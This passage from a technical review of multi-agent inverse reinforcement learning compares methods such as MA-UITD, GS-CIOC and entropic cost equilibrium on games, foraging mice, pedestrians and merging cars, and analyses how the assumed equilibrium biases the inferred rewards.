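| Experts | −21.592 | 0.722 | −7.228 | 3.581 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.135 | −0.041 | −7.885 | 0.516 |
| MAMQL | −28.098 | 0.468 | −7.443 | 2.587 |
| MA-UITD | −21.848 | 0.586 | −7.319 | 2.953 |

MA-UITD came closest to the experts in every column, without the simulator that MAMQL and MA-AIRL need. Its lead over MAMQL in *Gems* is uncertain, because MAMQL's return had a standard deviation of 0.542 across the three runs, larger than the 0.366 gap between the two methods. Half of the gems the experts collected were purple and half were private. Purple gems made up 44.8% of MA-UITD's total, with little variation. MAMQL averaged 50.9% but varied by more than ten percentage points, and MA-AIRL's agents collected no purple gems.

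The recovered rewards differed more. In *Simple Spread*, their correlation with the true rewards was 0.940 for MA-UITD, 0.641 for MA-AIRL and −0.140 for MAMQL. In *Gems*, the correlations were 0.711, 0.230 and 0.142. MA-UITD succeeded in *Simple Spread* partly because its reward network received the distances between agents and from agents to landmarks, which the true reward depends on. The other methods received the same information, so the comparison is fair, but an analyst studying animals would have to guess which quantities matter.

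These tests, the only ones with rivals, used discrete actions and left out noise-contrastive estimation, the part of MA-UITD that makes continuous actions possible. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary maximum likelihood because the normaliser was then a sum over at most nine actions.

### Continuous tests without rivals

In the continuous versions, Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD only with the experts. Pearson correlation measures linear agreement between learned and true rewards, and rank correlation measures how similarly they rank outcomes.

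| Game and role | Experts' return | MA-UITD's return | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simple Spread* | −33.338 | −36.783 | 0.828 | 0.388 |
| *Simple Push*, adversary | −0.063 | −2.286 | 0.339 | 0.322 |
| *Simple Push*, good agent | −6.707 | −8.611 | 0.717 | 0.396 |
| *Gems*, Red and Blue | 3.337 | 3.983 | 0.663 and 0.643 | 0.294 and 0.305 |

Results were weakest on *Simple Push*, where both roles scored well below the experts and the adversary's reward had the lowest Pearson correlation. The good agent's correlation varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.219.

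Zhang and colleagues describe the *Gems* return as matching the experts', but it is 19% higher. Because the method is meant to explain the experts' behaviour, a higher return is also a mismatch. The agents may have cooperated more often than the experts, which would be consistent with the error that correlated actions can introduce. However, this explanation is uncertain because the discrete agents cooperated slightly less often than the experts.

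Most correlations are lower than in the discrete versions. In *Simple Spread*, for instance, the rank correlation fell from 0.942 to 0.388. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many continuous transitions have nearly equal rewards, so small errors change their order. For *Simple Spread* and *Simple Push*, they used a different algorithm to train the continuous experts, so continuous actions may not be the only cause of the lower correlations.

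MA-UITD could have been compared with several existing methods. Other researchers had already run MA-AIRL on continuous tasks, behavioural cloning needs only the recordings, and the fish-school algorithm was designed for continuous actions. An analyst could also apply an offline single-agent method to each agent in turn. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) presents one such method and compares it with three others. Comparing MA-UITD with single-agent methods would show whether its model of the other agents improves the inferred rewards.

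### Foraging mice

Zhang and colleagues also applied MA-UITD to recordings of five pairs of mice. The mice in a pair received a reward only if they both went to the same reward zone. During training, one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The state was the positions of both mice's necks, and each mouse's action was the two-dimensional movement of its own neck, without binning.

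Because a mouse's reward could depend on almost anything, Zhang and colleagues limited it to three components: the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The inferred rewards depended mainly on own position for leaders, while those for followers rose strongly when their partner was near. At a distance of 0.07 in the study's units, followers valued proximity more than leaders did ($p = 0.026$).

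This fits the idea that leaders go to places and followers stay with leaders. But the restricted features allow another explanation. The three components are added, so they can't represent a reward that a mouse gets only when both animals are in the same zone. A follower that cares only about this outcome could appear to enjoy being near its partner anywhere. With five pairs and a test at one distance, the result is a hypothesis for further experiments, which could check whether followers still stay close when doing so no longer earns a reward.

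Basing the reward only on the state an agent reaches creates a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a reward can also depend on actions if the state records them. The mouse data contain positions but not speeds, so the reward cannot include the effort of running. A mouse that dislikes running may therefore appear to prefer nearby places. Rewards in continuous control often include effort, as they do for the three robots on which Wälchli and colleagues tested their algorithm.

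### States missing from the recordings

Suppose two walkers in the corridor never collide in any recording. If the sampled alternatives include steps that would have caused a collision, noise-contrastive estimation lowers their scores because nobody took them. But the temporal-difference loss covers only recorded steps. Without a simulator to show where the untaken steps lead, the loss doesn't connect their low scores to the collisions that would have followed, so the network can lower the successor features for those steps and leave the reward for a collision at almost any value.

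If the walkers sometimes come close, the reward network may extrapolate from near misses. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewards outside the recorded states depend largely on the type of network and the penalties used in training. In their plots for the mice, they also shade the shortest distances, where they had little data.

Missing states are likely to be a bigger problem in larger groups, because the same number of recordings covers a smaller share of the possible arrangements. All the tests of MA-UITD had two agents, and Zhang and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since each added agent requires only one more successor-feature network and set of weights, and the method never lists joint actions. The recordings would have fewer arrangements to cover if each agent observed only its nearest neighbours, as in the fish school of Wälchli and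 colleagues.

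## Linearising the dynamics around the observed behaviour

An analyst who knows the equations of motion can calculate where actions the agents didn't take would have led, which recordings don't show. Linearised methods approximate these dynamics as linear, and each agent's reward as quadratic, close to a recorded trajectory. The normaliser and the equilibrium then have formulas, as they did for the two people carrying a table.

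The main example is General-Sum Continuous Inverse Optimal Control (GS-CIOC), which extends Levine and Koltun's single-agent method to games. Muench and colleagues described it for two agents in their 2020 preprint. Neumeyer (the same person as Muench), Oliehoek and Gavrila extended it to any number of agents in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2021).

### A single action

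Suppose an agent takes one action $u$ with expected reward $f(u)$, and the noise level is 1. The analyst approximates $f$ by a quadratic around the recorded action $u^*$:

$$f(u) \approx f(u^*) + g\,(u-u^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}m\,(u-u^*)^2.$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the reward at $u^*$, and $m$ measures how sharply the reward bends downwards there. The normaliser is then the integral of a Gaussian curve, which gives the log-density of the recorded action:

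$$\log \pi(u^*) \approx -\frac{g^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{m}{2\pi}.$$

A reward therefore fits well if the recorded action lies near a peak (small $g$) and the peak is sharp (large $m$). Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation.

The formula is exact for the table carriers because their reward is quadratic. If person 1 shifts by 1.1, the slope is about 0.34 and $m$ is 8, so the formula gives the correct log-density, 0.11.

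The formula is much less accurate for the walker in the corridor who wants to avoid someone standing at 0. At the peak near 1.05, $m$ is about 4.4 and the estimated density is 0.84. The correct density is 0.39, because the walker could also have passed on the other side. At a recorded step of 0.2, the formula fails altogether, because the reward curves upwards there and the exponential of the quadratic has an infinite integral. The same happens for every step within about 0.53 of the centre, which includes about a fifth of this walker's steps.

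### Working backwards through the game

With several agents and many time steps, the analyst makes the same kind of approximation at every point of the recorded trajectory. Let $\delta s$ and $\delta u_j$ be small departures from the recorded state and from agent $j$'s recorded action. The dynamics become

$$\delta s' = A\,\delta s + \sum_j B_j\,\delta u_j,$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B_j$ contain the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and agent $j$'s action. Agent $i$'s reward becomes

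$$r_i \approx \text{constant} + p^\top\delta s + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta s^\top P\,\delta s + q^\top\delta u + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta u^\top R\,\delta u.$$

The slopes $p$ and $q$ and the curvatures $P$ and $R$ differ between agents and time steps. Like Neumeyer and colleagues' main derivation, this version leaves out terms that multiply states by actions.

The calculation then runs backwards from the last step. Suppose the analyst already has agent $i$'s value for the next state in the form $v_i^\top\delta s' + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta s'^\top W_i\,\delta s'$, plus a constant. (After the last step, there is no future reward and this value is zero.) Each step back in time has four parts:

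1. Add the reward to the value of the next state and average over the other agents' Gaussian policies. Their variances contribute only a constant, as in the table example, so the result $\bar Q_i$ is quadratic in agent $i$'s own action.
2. Take the exponential, which gives a Gaussian policy. Its precision, the inverse of its variance, is $M_i = -(R_{ii} + B_i^\top W_i B_i)$, where $R_{ii}$ is the curvature of agent $i$'s reward in its own action.
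3. Find the mean $\mu_i$ of each policy by setting the slope of $\bar Q_i$ to zero:

$$q_i + \sum_j R_{ij}\,\mu_j + B_i^\top\Big[v_i + W_i\Big(A\,\delta s + \sum_j B_j\,\mu_j\Big)\Big] = 0.$$

4. Put the means back into $\bar Q_i$ to get agent $i$'s value for the current state. It is quadratic again, because the means depend linearly on $\delta s$.

In the third part, each agent's mean depends on the other agents' means. This circularity makes games hard, but here it is only a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve for all the agents at once.

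Suppose the carriers' table slants by $s$, and each person's shift $u_i$ is added to the slant. Each person's reward falls by $u_i^2$ for effort and by three times the square of the slant that remains after the shifts. In the last step, the equations give each person's shift a mean of $-\tfrac{3}{7}s$ and a variance of $1/8$. One step earlier, the remaining slant also lowers later rewards, so each person corrects slightly more, by $-0.433s$ instead of $-0.429s$ on average, and the variance falls from 0.125 to 0.118.

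These policies give the log-density of every recorded action, and summing these log-densities over agents, steps and recordings gives the log-likelihood of the data. Software can differentiate through the whole backward calculation to find how the log-likelihood changes with each reward weight. The analyst then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, repeating the backward calculation after each change, without needing a simulator or a learned policy.

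As in the one-step table example, the means don't depend on the noise level. Neumeyer and colleagues point out that these means are also the Nash equilibrium of the linear-quadratic game. The method can therefore also fit recordings of perfectly rational agents, although it can then recover the reward only up to scale.

### Recovering known weights

Muench and colleagues first tested GS-CIOC on a game where the approximation is exact. Two agents walk towards a common goal and share a reward that falls with their distance from it, their effort and $(u_1+u_2)^2$, the term that kept the table straight in the carrying example. The true weights were 0.2, 1 and 3. Gradient ascent started with all three weights at 1 and recovered 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 from 2,000 simulated trajectories of 14 steps. It also recovered the weights when the two agents had different rewards.

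The simulated agents followed GS-CIOC's own policies, so the test confirms that the calculation is correct but doesn't measure the error from linearising. The 2,000 trajectories also contain 56,000 actions, enough to reduce the sampling error in the overall scale of the weights to less than 1%.

In a harder test in the journal version, Neumeyer and colleagues divided states and actions into a grid, computed the agents' policies by value iteration and used those policies to generate the data. In one task, two agents on crossing roads lose reward for being close to each other at the intersection. The penalty has the shape of a Gaussian curve, so the quadratic approximation is not exact. GS-CIOC had to estimate only the size of this penalty, which was 8 for both agents, and its estimates were 7.1 and 7.3. With these estimates, the agents' log-likelihood on test data was within 0.005 per step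 of its value under the true reward. Ignoring the interaction lowered the log-likelihood by about 0.34.

In another task, agent 2 wants to be near agent 1, while agent 1 wants agent 2 to reach a certain place and so has to lead it there. The analyst had to infer all six weights. The table gives their sizes.

| Weight | True value | Estimate, quadratic attraction | Estimate, Gaussian attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
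| Agent 1, acceleration | 10 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Agent 1, speed | 10 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Agent 2, acceleration | 10 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Agent 2, speed | 10 | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| Agent 2, being near agent 1 | 10 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Agent 1, agent 2's position | 25 | 23.9 | 34.3 |

With quadratic attraction, every estimate is within 5% of the true value. Neumeyer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the grid. With Gaussian attraction, the last estimate is 37% too high, yet the agents' combined log-likelihood on test data is −3.37, compared with −3.36 under the true reward. The two sets of weights therefore fit the recordings almost equally well, and it might be hard to choose between them even with a method that makes no approximations.

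### The check against value iteration

GS-CIOC can also predict behaviour from a known reward. Since there is no recording to expand around, the preprint's iterative version starts from a guessed trajectory, computes the policies near it, moves the trajectory towards their means and repeats. Muench and colleagues applied this to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing and an approaching car, over 12 time steps. Planning with this known reward took 0.5 seconds on a graphics card, and 0.6 seconds for 100 trajectories at once.

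They compared the results with value iteration on a grid. The mean paths were close, but the iterative version got stuck in local optima, and its paths slightly overshot or undershot the reference depending on the starting trajectory. The pedestrian had only quadratic rewards, and the spread of its path matched the reference well. The car also had a non-quadratic reward for keeping clear of the pedestrian, and GS-CIOC underestimated the spread of its path.

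The corridor example shows how such a bias can arise. The Gaussian fitted at the right-hand peak has a variance of 0.23, while the walker's steps to the right of centre have a variance of about 0.25. The quadratic matches the reward at the peak but falls too steeply towards the centre, where the true reward levels off. Such an error also distorts the scale of the inferred weights.

### The entropic cost equilibrium

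Mehr and colleagues reached nearly the same equations from control theory. They call their continuous version of the quantal response equilibrium the entropic cost equilibrium. For linear dynamics with Gaussian disturbances and quadratic costs, they prove that agent $i$'s policy is Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } -P_i s - \alpha_i, \qquad \text{variance } \big(R_{ii} + B_i^\top Z_i B_i\big)^{-1}.$$

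Because these are costs, $R_{ii}$ here measures how sharply agent $i$'s cost rises with its own effort, and $Z_i$ is the curvature of its expected future cost. The gain $P_i$ determines how strongly the agent reacts to the state. The analyst computes all of these backwards in time with a multi-agent form of the Riccati recursion, a standard tool for linear-quadratic control. The disturbances, which GS-CIOC leaves out, add only a constant to the expected cost, so they don't change the policies.

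For other dynamics and costs, Mehr and colleagues use an iterative version. They simulate a starting trajectory, linearise around it, solve the resulting game and move part of the way towards the new mean actions. If the trajectory would change too much, they halve the step. Once the trajectory converges, they sample behaviour from the Gaussian policies around it.

Their inverse method uses this solver in a loop. Each agent's cost is a weighted sum of features $\phi_i$, such as effort or closeness to others, and the update is

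$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\phi_i] - \mathbb{E}_{w}[\phi_i]\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a step size and the second average comes from trajectories sampled under the current weights. If the recorded agents come closer to each other than the simulated ones, the update lowers the cost of being close. For a single agent, this is gradient ascent on the likelihood. In a game, that holds only if the other agents' policies stay fixed, so Mehr and colleagues update one agent at a time and solve the game again after each update.

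This takes much longer than GS-CIOC's single backward calculation. Mehr and colleagues report that inferring the costs on a laptop took about 2 hours with two agents and 26 hours with three, although each planning problem took only about 10 and 63 milliseconds per iteration, respectively.

They tested their method in simulations where two or three agents had to reach their goals without colliding. They inferred the costs from 200 recordings, then compared the features of behaviour from new starting positions under the inferred and the true costs. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. With two agents, the divergence ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 for their method and from 0.07 to 1.90 for Levine and Koltun's single-agent method. With three agents, their method was better on most features, but in one of the two tasks the single-agent method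 matched every agent's effort more closely.

The comparison favours the multi-agent method in two ways. The recorded agents followed the same approximate equilibrium that method uses, and the single-agent method received the trajectories in short pieces because it was too slow on full ones.

Mehr and colleagues also used 87 recordings of real cars merging onto a highway from one ramp in China. The merging car and the car behind it are the players in the game, while the car ahead is treated as a moving obstacle. The method inferred weights for nine features. The table compares simulated with real behaviour and includes the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-designed model of car following that the team fitted to the same data.

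| Average | Real cars | Mehr and colleagues | Intelligent Driver Model | Single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed of following car (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Gap between merging car and car ahead (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Gap between merging and following cars (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

Mehr and colleagues' method predicted the cars' positions about as well as the Intelligent Driver Model and better than the single-agent method. It also predicted both speeds most accurately, but it had the largest error on the gap between the merging and following cars, the only two players in the game. Mehr and colleagues consider all three methods similar on distances, which they describe as more uncertain than speeds.

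### Games that are already linear

If the dynamics are linear and the rewards quadratic, no approximation is needed, and the analyst can often calculate the weights from the observed policies. Suppose two carriers both have weight $a$ on effort and $c$ on the remaining slant, and each responds to a slant $s$ with an average shift of $-\tfrac{3}{7}s$ in the last step. The equilibrium response is $-\tfrac{c}{a+2c}s$, so $c = 3a$, and the variance gives $a + c$ as before. Two carriers with different weights would give two responses and two variances, which determine all four weights.

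Real players can have more weights than the data can determine, as in Günther and colleagues' linear game, where a million pairs of weights fitted the same behaviour. Mehr and colleagues describe an early method for linear-quadratic games that makes the problem easier by assuming the analyst already knows the strategies of all the players but one, which leaves a single-agent problem. A later extension looks for costs that come closest to satisfying the conditions for an equilibrium in which all the players fix their plans in advance. In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) mention another approach, by Donge and colleagues, which combines updates of the control policy with updates of the cost.

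### Pedestrians with unknown dynamics

Nobody has exact equations for how a pedestrian moves, so Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, assume that people keep a constant velocity. They then apply the method of Mehr and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

The assumption causes a problem when people walk straight ahead at a steady speed. The approximated cost then has almost no curvature, and the matrix that should give the variance of their actions may not be a valid covariance matrix. Chandra and colleagues fix this by adding a positive amount to the variance of each action. They call this a trade-off between tractability and rationality, because it makes the simulated pedestrians more random. They chose the amount by trial and error and have no bound on how much it changes the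 equilibrium.

The added variance can also distort the inferred weights. If the analyst of the table carriers added 0.025 to every variance in the model, the rest of the model would have to account for a variance of 0.1 instead of the observed 0.125. The estimate of $a + c$ would then be 5 instead of 4, overstating how much the carriers care.

Chandra and colleagues recorded a busy intersection at the University of Texas at Austin with a laser scanner and processed the data into 20 pedestrian paths, five from each direction. They combined these in threes to make 500 cases, so each path appears in 75 of them. Most cases must therefore combine people who were not reacting to one another, although the game assumes they were. If the data were split into training and test sets by case, the same paths appear in both.

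On this dataset, called Speedway, the method's position errors were 0.26 and 0.60 metres. By the usual convention, the first is the average over the path and the second is the error at its end. Single-agent inverse reinforcement learning had errors of 0.40 and 0.80 metres, and the best neural-network predictor had 0.29 and 0.69. The new method's errors are only 35% and 25% lower than the single-agent method's, although the abstract reports a more than twofold improvement on Speedway. The improvement is more than twofold on five older pedestrian datasets, where the errors average 0.22 and 0.36 metres for the new method and 0.52 and 1.17 for the single-agent one.

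Chandra and colleagues conclude from the low errors that their method recovers the pedestrians' rewards most accurately, but these are errors in predicted positions only, and the true rewards are unknown.

### Linearising only to plan

Liu and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, linearises the game to plan trajectories but not to infer the costs. Their inverse method samples 30 alternative trajectories for each of 500 demonstrations and uses the sum over these samples as the normaliser. A neural network takes the agents' recent movements and a map of the scene and outputs each agent's weights on four costs: distance from the goal, closeness to others, leaving the lane and effort.

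The planner penalises departures from a reference policy, which is a Gaussian fitted around the current trajectory. The penalty is up to ten times stronger near obstacles and other agents than in open space. This is meant to keep agents close to familiar behaviour where mistakes are dangerous.

Liu and colleagues tested the framework on simulated demonstrations of agents swapping places and of five cars merging onto a highway. The table compares the framework with KLGame, an earlier method by Lidard and colleagues that uses a simpler network and the same penalty at a fixed strength. The figures come from 50 trials.

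| Task | Trajectory error, Liu and colleagues | Trajectory error, KLGame | Collisions, Liu and colleagues | Collisions, KLGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping places, 2 agents | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping places, 4 agents | 3.21 | 3.27 | 2 | 3 |
| Swapping places, 20 agents | 18.63 | 21.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Merging, 5 cars | 11.03 | 13.20 | 0 | 2 |

The framework made little difference with two or four agents and helped more in the crowded tasks, but its trajectory error grew steeply with the number of agents.

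The results for the inferred weights are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues define the parameter error as one minus the average cosine similarity between the true and estimated weights. As the weights are all positive, this error can't exceed 1, but the reported errors are 1.18 for four agents and 3.82 for 20. The network's training objective also includes a penalty for violations such as leaving the lane. According to the formula, this penalty depends only on the demonstrations and fixed cost terms, so it couldn't affect the network's weights. Yet changing its strength changed the results. In both cases, the code probably differs from the printed formulas.

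On a small computer, the planner took 35 milliseconds per step on average, within the 100 milliseconds available. After training it on people's joystick demonstrations, Liu and colleagues also ran it on two wheeled robots that had to swap places or cross paths near a person.

### Speed and small datasets

The speed of GS-CIOC is the best argument for linearising. Neumeyer and colleagues ran one backward calculation for 500 recorded points in 160 milliseconds on one processor core and 40 on a graphics card. At that speed, a thousand gradient steps should take minutes. Methods that learn a policy have to keep training it as the reward changes, and most also need new simulations.

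The computation seems to grow only polynomially with the number of agents. Neumeyer and colleagues expect factorial growth, which would rule out large groups, but the equations for the means have one unknown per action dimension, and the time to solve them grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. The other matrices also grow only polynomially. Including only each agent's nearest neighbours, as Neumeyer and colleagues suggest, would reduce the work further.

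Linearised methods should also need few recordings, because they usually infer a handful of weights instead of the parameters of a neural network. If every action component has the same known relation to the weights, about 200 components are enough to estimate the weights' overall scale to within 10%. A 14-step recording of two agents moving in a plane contains 56 components, so four recordings would be enough. Estimating several weights separately requires more recordings, especially if the weights have similar effects.

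Mehr and colleagues say their assumptions make the method more data-efficient than neural networks, but they don't test this by varying the number of recordings. This efficiency also depends on the analyst choosing the right features. If walkers care about something that none of the features measures, more recordings won't reveal it.

### Contacts and sharp constraints

Linearising requires dynamics and rewards with useful derivatives. Suppose two people push a heavy box that starts to slide only when their combined force reaches 50 newtons. In a recording where they push with a combined 40 newtons, the box stays still, and a slightly harder push would not move it either. The derivative of its motion with respect to force is therefore zero, and the linear model predicts that no force will move it. Walking, grasping and collisions involve similar abrupt changes when contact begins or ends.

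Sharp penalties cause the same problem in the reward, so they are usually replaced with smooth ones. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, the lane penalty is zero inside the lane and grows with the square of the distance outside it. This gives a useful slope once a car has left the lane. But for a car that stays well inside, the slope and curvature are both zero, so a linearised inverse method could not infer how much the driver wants to avoid leaving. Sampling alternative trajectories, as Liu and colleagues do, can reveal this if some samples leave the lane.

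Liu and colleagues penalise collisions with the negative logarithm of the squared distance between agents, which is smooth but not convex. If one agent moves at right angles to the line between the two, the distance grows in either direction and the cost falls, so the cost curves downwards along that path. Their proof that each linearised game has a unique Gaussian equilibrium requires that the cost not curve downwards in any direction, so it doesn't cover this collision term. A program can set these negative curvatures to zero, but it then solves a slightly different game.

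GS-CIOC needs only the precision $M_i$ of each agent's actions to be positive definite, which is a weaker requirement. A strong enough cost of effort can ensure this even near a possible collision. Neumeyer and colleagues warn that fitting can still become unstable if $M_i$ is not positive definite for a while, and they recommend a constrained optimisation technique that Levine and Koltun used for the same problem.

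The need for known dynamics is harder to fix. Assuming a constant velocity worked well enough to predict pedestrians, but for a mouse or a fish the analyst would first have to estimate the dynamics from data, and any error in the estimate would affect the inferred rewards.

### Local and true equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but a linearised solver compares each policy only with nearby ones. Muench and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor similar iterative ones find true Nash equilibria, because an agent may have a better response far from the current trajectory.

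In the corridor, suppose walker 2 stands at 0 and never moves, while walker 1 would like to be at 0.3. Walker 1's reward has two local peaks, one passing on the right at 1.18 and one passing on the left at −0.90. Passing on the right gives about 1.25 more reward, but a solver that starts on the left stays there. With noise, the correct policy passes on the left about 23% of the time, while the local policy around the left peak always does.

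This error matters less when GS-CIOC is used to infer rewards than it would in planning, because the approximation is centred on the agents' observed behaviour. As with Levine and Koltun's skilled driver, each action only has to be good compared with similar ones. Neumeyer and colleagues consider this local comparison an advantage, since searching for distant equilibria would take much more computation.

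But linearising loses evidence, such as the share of walkers who pass on the left, which depends on how strongly they prefer the right. With the linearised likelihood, the analyst has to infer this preference from walkers' exact positions on each side.

Mehr and colleagues' method is more exposed to local equilibria because it compares the recordings with behaviour from its own solver. If the recorded walkers use both sides and the solver finds only paths on the right, the recorded walkers are on average further from their target than the simulated ones. The update then lowers the weight on the target, so the walkers appear to care less about it than they do. Mehr and colleagues found that the inferred weights converged to the same values from different initial weights and with the agents in a different order. This suggests that the search for weights is reliable, but the solver could still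 return the same local equilibrium every time.

Starting the solver from many trajectories is a practical remedy, and GS-CIOC can process 100 at once in little more time than one. If the starting trajectories lead to different equilibria, the analyst can compare those equilibria with the recordings. To test a single equilibrium, the analyst can fix every agent's policy but one and search widely for a better response, which is only a single-agent problem. Any clear gain proves that the equilibrium was only local.

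## What to assume about how the agents respond to one another

Every method has to assume how the agents take one another into account, and the rewards it infers depend on this assumption. If a method assumes a kind of equilibrium that the recorded agents were not in, it will return the wrong rewards, even if its solver always finds the true equilibrium of that kind.

In single-agent problems, the reward inferred under a wrong model of behaviour is still well defined but need not be the agent's own, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), so the output may give no sign of a problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a mismatch between demonstrator and model leaves a bias that no number of demonstrations removes. Assuming the wrong noise level is a milder mistake, because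 it only multiplies the reward by a constant.

### Treating the others as moving obstacles

The simplest assumption is that the other agents would have followed their recorded paths whatever the agent being fitted did. The analyst can then fit one agent at a time with a single-agent method. Muench and colleagues note that two groups working on automated driving infer rewards this way, although those groups' planners model drivers as responding to each other.

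In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior*, Pinsler, Maag and colleagues applied a similar approach to nine homing pigeons, using satellite positioning data recorded every 0.2 seconds. Each bird's action was its acceleration in three dimensions. Its reward could depend on how close it was to the others, whether it flew in the same direction, where it was in the flock and how much effort it used. They considered most multi-agent methods unsuitable because these assume, for example, a central controller or the chance to collect new behaviour.

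Simulated birds that followed the inferred rewards flew as a flock, but the weights were harder to interpret. Pinsler and colleagues counted one bird as following another if its weight for that bird was more than one standard deviation above the flock's average. Some sets of features often produced circular hierarchies, and no hierarchy was consistent across flights, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found leaders and followers. Fitting each bird separately may be part of the reason. If a follower copies the leader's turns a moment later, its recorded path reveals where the leader is about to go. If the fit takes this path as given, the leader's turn can look like an attempt to stay near the follower.

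Muench and colleagues measured the error in their simulated game, where two agents with different weights walk towards a goal. The agents followed a noisy equilibrium, but the researchers fitted each one alone with Levine and Koltun's single-agent method. The estimates below are the midpoints of narrow ranges from three repetitions with 2,000 trajectories each.

| Weight | Agent 1, true | Agent 1, estimate | Agent 2, true | Agent 2, estimate |
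|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from goal | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Effort | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Sum of the two actions, squared | 2.50 | 1.95 | 3.00 | 2.05 |

The estimates are between 61% and 78% of the true weights. Because the percentages differ, multiplying all the estimates by one constant would not correct them.

The two table carriers show how such an error arises. Their true weights are $a = 1$ for missing a target and $c = 3$ for slanting the table. They move at the same moment, so person 1 can respond only to person 2's average shift. But the single-agent model assumes that person 1 knows person 2's actual shift in advance, and with these weights it predicts that person 1 will compensate for three quarters of every random deviation. Because person 1 doesn't compensate at all, the model can fit the behavior only by treating person 1 as noisier, which lowers both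 weights, and as less concerned about the table, which lowers $c$ further. With unlimited data, the best fit is $a \approx 0.83$ and $c \approx 1.81$.

The error comes from the variance of person 2's actions. If person 2 made the same shift every time, the fit would recover 1 and 3. Treating others as obstacles therefore works best when they are predictable and do not react to the agent in question.

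### One controller for everyone

The opposite assumption is that a single controller chooses everyone's actions to maximise one shared reward. The agents' actions can then be combined into one longer action vector, which a single-agent method can handle. This is the right model for robots run by one computer. Researchers have also applied it to pedestrians, where it implies that people communicate instantly and want the same things. Muench and colleagues call this an overly altruistic view of the world.

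Muench and colleagues compared a controlled pair of agents with an independent pair that had the same shared reward, whose weights were 0.2, 1 and 3. The two pairs took almost identical average paths, but the controlled agents' actions had 1.9 times the variance, and their deviations from the average had a correlation of −0.7, compared with −0.1 for the independent pair. They then fitted GS-CIOC, which assumes independent agents, to recordings of the controlled pair. The fitted weights were 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, about half the true values.

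The extra variance explains the halving. When a controller moves person 1 further right than usual, it can move person 2 further left to keep the table straight, so large deviations reduce the reward only slightly. An analyst who assumes the carriers act independently takes the extra variance as a sign that the carriers care less. As with the equilibrium behind MA-AIRL, the estimate of $a + c$ falls from 4 to 1.75, while the ratio stays correct because the average shifts are the same.

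The opposite mistake also distorts the ratio. If the recordings are of independent carriers but the analyst assumes a controller, the best fit is $a \approx 1.30$ and $c \approx 2.49$. A controller that cared about the table would coordinate the two shifts, so the lack of coordination makes the table seem less important.

Cooperating agents may also have different preferences. In a Pareto-efficient solution, no player can do better without another doing worse. Inga and colleagues model such cooperation as minimising the sum of the players' costs. In their ball-and-beam simulation, one player had a weight of 20 on the ball's position and the other a weight of 1, but their method estimated a weight of about 10.1 for both.

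The estimated total of 20.2 is close to the true 21, but cooperative behaviour depends only on the total, and the maximum-entropy principle gives no reason to attribute more of it to either player. An analyst who assumes full cooperation can therefore learn the group's combined reward but not how much of it belongs to each player.

### Plans made in advance and plans that react

For agents who pursue their own goals, the equilibrium concept depends on what they can observe. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each agent sees only the initial state and commits to a whole sequence of actions. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each agent has a rule for choosing actions based on the current state, and these rules must remain an equilibrium from every state the game could reach.

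In *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) show that the same cost functions can produce very different behaviour in the two cases. In one example, a leader tries to bring a follower to a certain point while the follower tries to catch the leader, and both are penalised for effort.

In the open-loop equilibrium, the leader never moves, because the follower's plan is already fixed and nothing the leader does can change where the follower goes. In the feedback equilibrium, the leader moves because it expects the follower to follow. Suppose both start 10 metres from the point on a line, each has two moves, and all the costs are squares with weight 1. In the feedback equilibrium, the leader walks 3.6 metres towards the point and then stops, while the follower walks 2.1 metres and then another 0.7. With open-loop plans,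 both would stay where they started.

An analyst who assumes open-loop plans cannot explain the leader's walk by a wish to influence the follower, and has to attribute it to another motive, such as wanting to be at the point itself. Li and colleagues warn that open-loop methods may fail to infer the correct costs in feedback games. In their tests on data from feedback equilibria, their method was more robust than an open-loop baseline and generalised better.

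Open-loop methods are still attractive because they are easier to compute. The analyst can write the equilibrium conditions for a whole trajectory at once, and with complete recordings some of these methods lead to a convex problem, in which every local solution is also global. In a feedback equilibrium, the conditions at each time step contain those of later steps. Li and colleagues also show that the cost functions that best fit feedback data can form several disconnected sets. The open-loop assumption is reasonable for players who cannot see each other or must commit in advance, but it is hard to defend for two people walking towards each other.

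### What "unbiased" means in Inga and colleagues' results

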